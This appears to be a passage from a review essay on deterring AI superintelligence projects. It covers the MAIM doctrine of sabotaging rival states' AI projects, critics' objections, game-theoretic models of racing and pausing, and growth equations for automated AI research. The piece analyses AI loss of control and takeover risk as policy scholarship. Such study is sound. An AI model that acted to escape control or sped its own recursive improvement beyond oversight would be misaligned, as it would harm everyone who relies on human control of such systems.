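Rivals also need to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, or they might attack data centres that only run chatbots. The paper proposes inspections modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check on military deployments. It also suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that AI might eventually make the inspections easier to accept. A human inspector could learn a company's secrets and pass them on, whereas an AI inspector could examine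 the code and report only whether the facility was complying.

These tools differ in whether a state can use them alone, and the more cooperative ones could gradually replace the others:

| | One state acting alone | States acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a project is doing | Espionage | Verification |
| Stopping it | Sabotage | A joint off-switch |

Deterrence would not restrain someone who doesn't care about the consequences. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that only rational actors can be allowed to have destabilising AI, and it proposes measures against chip smuggling to keep the technology from extremists and rogue regimes. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, has since warned that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. The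 essay is about the companies, not deterrence between states, but if the warning is right, some of the people with influence over whether a recursion begins would be hard to deter with the threat of a ruined data centre.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The two arrangements work differently, and Hendrycks said in the interview that the acronym was largely an allusion.

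Under MAD, a nuclear state retaliates after it is attacked, so it needs weapons that can survive the first strike and must know who launched it. Under MAIM, rivals act before they are harmed, disabling a project they believe is about to threaten them. If they succeed, they have nothing to retaliate for. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore dismiss the objection that a victim might not be able to identify a saboteur. A leader that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start it, even if it will never learn who was responsible.

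MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, since the leader loses the benefit of its project and perhaps nothing more. It becomes deterrence by punishment on the upper rungs of the escalation ladder, where rivals may threaten assets unrelated to AI. The basic threat, to quietly sabotage a rival's research, is easier to believe than a nuclear one, and states are more likely to carry it out, because destroying an enemy's cities in response to an attack could be suicidal.

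Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call both pre-emption. By the usual distinction both are preventive, because neither Iran's programme nor an AI project is an imminent attack. The comparison helps show how disabling a project might work, but it is less encouraging about deterrence, because a state that has to keep disrupting a rival's programme has not deterred the rival from pursuing it. Iran also cannot do the same to the United States, whereas MAIM is meant for two nuclear-armed powers that can each disable the other's AI projects. A state in that position may be able to deter its rival without threatening retaliation, but it still has to worry that the rival will retaliate if it carries out the sabotage.

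MAIM is also meant to be temporary, whereas MAD has lasted for generations. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### When the rival would have to act

Under the strict argument for disruption, the rival must act before the leader automates its research. Under MAIM, the rival only has to make its threat by then. It watches the leader's project, and if the leader starts a recursion, the rival escalates step by step until the project stops.

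For deterrence to work, the rival must notice the recursion, decide on a response and carry it out before the leader has an AI that nobody can resist. Suppose, for illustration, that these steps take three months, two months and one month. If the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, the rival finishes with six months to spare. If it takes three weeks, the leader has superintelligence before the rival notices anything, which would support the strict argument.

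*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't say how many months a recursion would last. The closest figure it gives is a decade of progress in a year. In the podcast Hendrycks spoke of a state starting the process and having superintelligence "say a year later". Hendrycks and Khoja make the firmest statement in their essay, where they say that most projections put the time at months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". Some of their critics think it could take only days or weeks.

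The same essay warns that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage shortly after it began research at machine speed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is plenty of time. MAIM works only if the recursion is slow enough for a rival to interrupt and fast enough for the rival to fear it. A recursion that took a year might satisfy both conditions. At a tenfold pace, however, the leader would make five years' worth of progress in the six months a rival might take to respond.

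The rival must also see the recursion begin. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show whether people or AIs are directing the research inside it. A rival needs spies or inspectors to learn that, which is why so much of the paper's advice is about keeping projects open to view. In the two-period example, a rival that could find out in time lost nothing by waiting, and MAIM is meant to create that situation. The leader cannot credibly promise to be moderate once it is strong, but the rival does not have to rely on a promise while the leader leaves its data centres exposed.

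Under MAIM, states could still act against a project before the recursion. According to the paper, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk, and a nervous rival could come to believe that early. States can also use the lower rungs of the ladder at any time. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for moving the red line. If a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence to leave a useful margin, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit. MAIM would then largely match the strict argument on timing, though states would still threaten before attacking.

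### Beyond the standoff

The usual alternative to this kind of deterrence is an agreement to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. The ability to sabotage provides some enforcement from the start, without a treaty. It also gives a state a reason to accept inspections, because rivals are less likely to attack a project by mistake if they can examine it. Verification and agreed limits could then replace spying and threats. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not hurry to build a system of verification and limits without a strong motive, and that the standoff provides one.

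Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to deter. Rehman and colleagues had objected that a leader which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats aimed at the recursion to push even a leader determined to reach superintelligence whatever the consequences towards less risky methods. The leader would also have to divert money and effort from research to protection. And if it fortified its sites and refused to talk after repeated warnings, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

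The first two benefits seem real, though a leader's heavy spending on protection may succeed, which would leave its rivals less time to act. The third comes very late, because by the time rivals had confirmed their fears, the project would be hardened and they would still have to choose between attacking it and living with the result. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. MAIM is supposed to preserve that hope, so it becomes less stable as projects become harder to disrupt or steal from.

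The proposal also does not rule out automated research permanently. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that if humanity attempts a recursion, it should do so in a controlled setting, with long preparation and close oversight, and without the competitive pressure that makes people accept high risks. Hendrycks suggested in the interview that other states might tolerate a recursion that was multilateral or that clearly shared the benefits, but he thought this would come much later. Such a recursion would be much slower, because people would have to inspect each stage.

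## The critics: draw the line earlier, or do not strike

MAIM lets the leader go up to the point of automating its research and relies on rivals to stop it there. Some critics agree that rivals are running out of time to act but think that point is much too late. Others think threatening to attack a nuclear power's laboratories would create more danger than it removed.

### The case for an earlier line

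The first group of critics does not object to force. In *TIME* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with participating countries willing to bomb a rogue data centre. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis starts from that proposal and measures MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence.

| Condition | How MAIM fares |
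|---|---|
| 1. No state can do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Weak, because a project can creep forward and the line is very close to the danger |
| 2. Rivals can monitor the line | Fails, because outsiders cannot reliably tell how capable a project's AI is |
| 3. Rivals can communicate the line clearly | Fails, because nobody has defined a "destabilising" project precisely |
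| 4. Rivals are able to carry out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| 5. Rivals are willing to carry it out | Doubtful for open attacks, though an escalation ladder may help |
| 6. The threatened loss outweighs the possible gain | Probably fails, because a delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
| 7. The leader responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make a government either cautious or reckless |

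Abecassis considers the red line the main problem. AI improves at many things at once, so a laboratory that sets out to build the best programming model will probably also build one that is better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can add to its abilities after training. If they don't know when they are about to cross the line, a foreign government that relies on spies has little chance of knowing.

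A rival also has very little room for error. A company may have ordinary commercial reasons to let AI write software by itself, and that is a short step from AI that does all the research. A rival that waits until the leader deploys automated researchers is acting "as late in the game as one could possibly react". The leader could also use salami tactics, advancing in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack.

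Abecassis also finds MAIM's reasoning circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can only threaten to respond to violations it can detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them. It could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as harmless data centres or assets unrelated to AI, until the leading state admitted inspectors. Abecassis thinks such blackmail would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist it.

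Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with the spying and sabotage that states can already do alone, and develop into inspections later. This breaks the circle if the spying is already good enough, and they cite the lax security at most laboratories as a reason to think it is. They expect a recursion to be slow enough to interrupt, and would move the line earlier if it proved too fast. Abecassis partly disagrees about the sequence, and wants to start with the earlier line because a state that discovers the later one was too late may not get a second chance.

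The earlier line would apply to making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. Both are much easier to observe than a model's abilities. Abecassis accepts that this would delay some benefits of advanced AI, since the aim would be to prevent its development altogether.

Moving the line earlier makes the first three conditions easier to meet but others harder. Large data centres already exist, so rivals would be demanding that a state give up something it has, which is usually harder than discouraging it from trying something new. The state would also lose a great deal of ordinary wealth, so the threat would have to be heavy. And few governments would believe that a rival would risk war over a chip factory because of what its chips might make possible years later. Abecassis leaves open why states have not already used threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to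 stop AI progress. Perhaps no government is worried enough yet, in which case no credible threat would back an early red line.

An early line might also become outdated. *Against racing to AGI* points out that algorithms and hardware would keep improving under any deterrence regime, until developers could pass today's frontier without big data centres. States would have to keep lowering the limit. A limit on making chips would last longer, because even scattered projects need chips, but it would not affect those already in use.

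### Could self-interest produce a moratorium?

States would need fewer threats if they wanted to stop anyway. Critics of a moratorium usually assume that they don't, because a state that pauses while its rival continues will lose the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that whether states want to stop depends on how bad it would be to lose control of a superintelligence.

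In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, with terrible results for both states. A pausing state moves more slowly and, if it still gets there first, keeps control. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs C. If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause as well when

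C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

where P is its chance of winning if both states make the same choice and s, here 0.85, is the chance that a racing winner keeps control. B is the speed advantage from racing. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

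| | Both race if C is below | Both pause, whatever the other does, if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Inspections would help most in this range. The MAIM paper's objection to a voluntary halt also applies here, since each state needs some assurance that the other won't cheat.

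In a winner-takes-all race, being dominated has a value of 0 and winning has a value of 1, while C measures how much worse extinction is than domination. A government might well put C above 1.6 if it considers extinction much worse than foreign domination, but one that considers them equally bad puts C at 0 and races. The third premise of the argument for disruption, that the leader's advantage would threaten the rival's survival, therefore makes a moratorium harder to reach.

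The state that is behind is harder to persuade. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning an equal contest in the first of these cases, it is willing to join a pause once C reaches 0.4, while the rival is willing only once C reaches 2.8. The model also doesn't include an option for the rival to attack. A rival that would race from behind might prefer sabotage, and the leader's willingness to pause might depend on whether it expected that.

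Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters by AI researchers, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have founded. This is reasonable evidence that concern has grown, but weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would weigh loss of control against American dominance. Roussel and colleagues accept that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited.

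### Can a vague red line deter?

Critics who reject preventive attack also criticize the red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem of salami tactics as Abecassis. They see no obvious point at which China would decide the United States had gone too far if it approached superintelligence gradually.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never required a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. They also compare red lines to laws that require people to behave "reasonably", which constrain behaviour without defining the word.

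They argue that a threat to sabotage anyone who builds "AGI" would be too vague, but that a threat to sabotage fully autonomous AI research would give governments a starting point for talks. If the talks failed, a minor act of sabotage would itself show the leader that it had gone too far.

Delaney later gave this view some support in an analysis for IAPS. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew its incursions would always go unpunished.

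MAIM's proponents are right that a red line need not be precise. But in their examples, and in Delaney's, the act is easy to notice once it happens. A country knows when its power grid has failed or a jet has entered its airspace. Abecassis cites Taiwan, where the United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond to a Chinese invasion, but the invasion would be obvious. In an AI project, the line may be vague and the act hidden as well. A cautious leader might still stay well back from such a line, but a bold one could cross it without its rival noticing, and the vagueness would then give the rival another reason to hesitate.

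### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch crosses an unmistakable line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who is responsible. The victim's own weapons will probably survive the attack and are very likely to reach their targets if it retaliates. Nuclear weapons do not escape their owners' control, and both sides understand the arrangement. For AI projects, they consider the clarity of the line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding inadequate, and the other three conditions uncertain.

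Some of these objections do not apply to MAIM. MAIM does not rely on retaliation, so a rival does not need forces that can survive an attack by the leader's AI. An unsigned reply beneath the article, apparently from one of the MAIM authors, says that the comparison seems to be about AIs attacking one another, whereas MAIM is about states sabotaging AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja add that nuclear deterrence has worked even though its assumptions have often fit reality poorly.

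The lack of a shared understanding is harder to dismiss. MAIM deters a government only if that government expects sabotage, so *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM can work only if the main players already believe in it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they will. Governments see training an AI model as a normal commercial activity, unlike bombing a data centre, and may not change that view in time. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That shows that attitudes can change completely, but nuclear deterrence developed after the world had seen what atomic bombs do to cities.

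Wildeford and Delaney's strongest point is that the leader can deter the sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said that it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would risk that response if it disabled an American AI project, and it might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat to show that vague red lines work. If such a threat protects the power grid, it could also protect the data centres, which must be vulnerable for MAIM to work.

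The United States could therefore reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, strengthening their defences and making it hard for China to judge their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks firm agreements on red lines and escalation. The unsigned reply accepts that promising massive retaliation is a plausible way to escape MAIM, though a destabilising one.

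The critics also doubt that any leader would get far enough ahead to justify disrupting its project, partly because China could steal its models. The reply is that theft is itself a kind of disruption, since it narrows the capability gap. A rival that could keep stealing the best models would have a much less dangerous option than destroying them.

### RAND's objection: a hair trigger

Rehman and two colleagues at RAND objected to MAIM within weeks of its publication. In a commentary, they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia because neither could tell when the critical moment had arrived. Mazarr, one of the three, has since restated their reasons in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory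 without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war. He also argues that the threat of attack encourages the leader to hurry, because it could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first.

The last of these is especially a problem for MAIM, because a threat meant to slow the leader may speed it up if the leader thinks it can finish first. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, raises a similar worry about intelligence gathering. It warns that poor observation could lead states to miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project.

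Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. Frightened states would spy on one another and consider sabotage even if no one had proposed a doctrine, and MAIM's escalation ladder and inspections are meant to make that less dangerous. This argument defends the ladder and the inspections well, but it is a weaker defence of telling states to improve their means of sabotage and advertise their readiness to use them, which could frighten a government that had not been considering an attack. *Against racing to AGI* reaches no conclusion on whether deterrence or an open race is more likely to lead to nuclear war.

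### Making an attack unnecessary

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, starts from a different forecast, in which superintelligence emerges through many small steps and arrives in some fields long before others. Discoveries would still need testing and factories would still have to be built, so many advantages would take years to become useful. Mazarr expects no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. According to most of the reports he has seen, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model.

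Mazarr therefore recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to gather as much intelligence as possible about foreign projects and keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. Above all, it would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI accidents. These precautions would be useful even without a great-power confrontation, because terrorists and malfunctioning AI systems could cause many of the same harms.

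Mazarr argues that nuclear peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, because the other could always retaliate. MAIM reverses this by keeping both sides ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja had already warned that a hidden, heavily protected race would cause panic. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also makes a project look more like a bid for dominance. Under Mazarr's plan, the United States would also conceal parts of its AI infrastructure while learning all it can about China's. If China did the same, each country would know less about the other.

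One objection to the forecast is that small steps can follow one another very quickly. If the leading side's AI doubled in capability every month, it would have no dramatic breakthrough to announce, but a six-month lead would still leave its rival's AI far behind. Mazarr's argument therefore requires the steps to be slow as well as small, and Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change how leaders on both sides behave.

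In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rely less on any one forecast. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if it absorbs it and can still respond. Their strategy applies this idea to the American AI industry and to the country's defences against AI-enabled forces.

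The two-period example shows how better protection could help. The rival struck because its chance of success was 0.6 and would later fall to 0.1, leaving the leader to dictate terms. If better protection cut the initial chance to 0.5, the strike would be worth 0.9, less than the 1.0 available from a bargain, and the rival would wait. But protection takes time to build, and a rival that saw the work begin might strike while its chance was still 0.6. A leader would therefore do best to start long before anyone felt threatened.

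### Making restraint believable

Protection does not reassure a rival about what the leader will do with its advantage. Patell and Guest look for ways to make a promise of restraint credible. They call the two familiar obstacles the power shift problem (the gains from dominance may exceed any penalty for breaking the promise) and the type shift problem (a government's intentions may change).

States often try to prove their intentions with costly signals, acts too expensive for a bluffer. Most of these work badly here. Suppose an aggressive government values dominance at 100. If it spends 40 now to look peaceful, that money is gone whatever it does later, so it still gains 100 by exploiting its advantage. It also has more to gain than a peaceful government from avoiding an early attack, so it is willing to spend the money, and the rival learns nothing from the spending. Spending in later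 instalments fails for the same reason if the state must make it however it behaves.

A public promise is better because the state is penalized only if it breaks its word. But in Patell and Guest's formal model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance, which the model sets at 100. Damage to the country's reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty once it no longer depends on anyone's goodwill.

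The remaining type of signal is a loss that a state accepts up front and recovers by keeping its promise. The United States might, for example, place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive American government could try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host at the same time as its main target. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

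They also suggest milder steps. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could take more control over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. A later government could undo any of these steps, but together they might reassure a rival that was already unsure whether it was in danger. It would be much harder to guarantee that American AI would never help with conquest, because the rival would have to confirm that no secret model lacked the restriction and that a restricted model would not help build an unrestricted successor.

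Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss promises of this kind, saying that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could build trust deliberately. Most of Patell and Guest's measures could work alongside MAIM, because a somewhat reassured rival would be less likely to sabotage a project on weak evidence. Mazarr's promise never to attack an AI project is incompatible with MAIM, which depends on the threat of such attacks.

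### Where the disagreement is about facts

In an analysis for IAPS, Delaney makes a rough estimate of how likely the MAIM forecast is. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay the American effort by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives the whole forecast a probability of about 25 per cent. These are one person's estimates, and a reader who changed any of them might favour different advice. Delaney recommends some measures whatever the odds, including research on verification and AI safety.

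The rest of the advice depends mainly on the following questions:

- Does automated research keep accelerating by itself, and how long does it take to produce something a rival could not resist? MAIM's escalation ladder needs at least months. If the process took only weeks, Abecassis's earlier line would make much more sense.
- Does the leader's advantage grow beyond the rival's reach? Mazarr's approach is safest if other countries stay close behind, whether through their own research or by theft.
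- Could a rival tell in time that the leader was approaching the danger, and how long would sabotage hold the leader back? A few weeks' delay would hardly be worth the risk of war.
- Would a government really attack a nuclear power's AI projects, and would the threat make the leader slow down or hurry?
- Could a leader give a rival good reason to believe that it would not abuse a decisive advantage?
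- How likely is it that the winner would lose control of its AI? The higher the risk, the less a promise of restraint is worth to the rival, and the more reason the leader has to stop for its own sake.

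## Whether automated research sustains its own acceleration

The argument for disruption relies on the assumption that once AI does the work of AI research, progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. Economists have a standard equation for when this would happen, and several have tried to estimate its parameters.

### A growth equation for AI research

Let A stand for how efficiently a laboratory's AI uses computing power, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

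dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding. People who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling the workforce less than doubles the pace of research. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises by a factor of about 1.4.

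The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the workforce stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

Automation changes the equation because the labour no longer comes from outside. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C, the amount of labour is C × A, since every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more artificial researchers. Replacing L with CA gives

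dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Everything in front of A is now constant, so it can be written as a single number k:

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The returns parameter, r, is greater than 1 when λ is greater than β. In that case, progress accelerates by itself, because the labour gained from each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of ideas slows it down.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes, only for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

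| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 per cent longer | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13 per cent shorter | 52 days | 2 years 11 months |
| 1.5 | 29 per cent shorter | 8 days | 1 year 8 months |

Small differences in r can change the kind of growth. Below 1, the AI keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time (about 20 months at r = 1.5). Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects AI to become infinitely capable. Some limit would stop the process first, but the equation could still describe the growth well over a very large range.

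In the two imaginary laboratories described at the start, the next halving of computing costs took three times as much work as the last in one and one and a half times as much in the other. Those cases correspond to r values of about 0.4 and 1.4.

Ord regards the equation as something of a lower bound because it describes only growth in efficiency, and AI could also work on making itself smarter. But the equation leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, so it could be too optimistic.

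### How strong the loop is now

The equation assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition that also covers a laboratory where people still do some of it. They express it in elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

E₁ + E₂ × E₃ > 1

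E₁, which is 1 − β in Ord's notation, is the direct effect of today's algorithms on the rate of further progress. E₂ is the effect of more capable AI on that rate, and E₃ is the effect of better algorithms on the AI's capability. The sum, called the total elasticity, serves the same purpose as r.

To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three numbers whose product has to exceed 1.

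The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, efficiency and effort have each been roughly tripling every year, which makes the return about 1.

The estimate of how capability responds to better algorithms uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The relationship between this score and computing power gives a value of about 6.5.

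The remaining factor is the amount by which more capable AI raises research effort. For the product to exceed 1, this factor must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Nobody has measured the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues get a rough figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent, the staff would have needed a gain of about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.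 Research as a whole would also speed up by less than the staff did, because labour is only one of its inputs.

On these figures, AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest models may be doing better. The threshold could also be wrong. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one of tenfold a year across the whole process of developing a model. Using that estimate and keeping their other numbers unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent gain from the survey. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit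 of it yields less, and the threshold rises.

A more direct test suggests that the loop is weak. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing per attempt. Returns on spending on human researchers diminished much more slowly. If that held for AI research in general, a laboratory could not get far by running more copies of the same model and would need better models.

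### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The growth equation implies that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, AI therefore improves in two ways. It can become more capable, meaning it can do a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, meaning it gets more done per chip on the tasks it can already do. Acceleration sustains itself only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same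 chips over more work.

Tadepalli calculates a separate ratio for each. These ratios have the same threshold of 1 as the exponent r, but they are a different measure. The efficiency ratio compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient every year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore yields only slightly more than the doubling of efficiency needed to keep the process going.

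The ratio for capability leaves a wider margin, at 3.45. Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates around 60 per cent of the research work still left to people, and attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

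All of these inputs are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency ratio and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability ratio. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from the plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli says explicitly that this figure is not a probability, so it does not mean even odds of an intelligence explosion. The ranges only reflect how far the published evidence spreads.

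The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli collects earlier estimates of the same kind of ratio, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

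### Computing power as a bottleneck

Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers, but laboratories also need chips to test ideas. With a fixed number of chips, a large group of AI researchers might spend most of its time waiting for results, or it might design its experiments so carefully that it needs far fewer experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion still requires λ to be greater than β. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advanced, in which case human researchers could have set one off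 without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

They use data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The basic idea is to see how the amount of computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They run the analysis in two versions, with opposite results:

| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
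|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can easily replace it |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour cannot replace it |

A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because the relevant prices moved in opposite directions. A given amount of calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that computing took up a growing share of their spending, as one would expect if they were replacing labour with cheap chips. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on something whose price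 was rising, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

Neither estimate is conclusive, because there are only 27 observations and the most important input is a guess. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that around 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would especially undermine the second version, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

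Limited computing power could also hold back progress because some algorithmic improvements only pay off in large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale produced all but a factor of about 2.6. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips might not be able to repeat those gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that companies may have found methods suited to ever larger training runs because they kept building larger computers. Researchers short of chips might look for and find other methods.

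### What full automation could do without acceleration

Even if progress did not keep accelerating, the initial jump from automation might be large. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. They assume that the company's computing power stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

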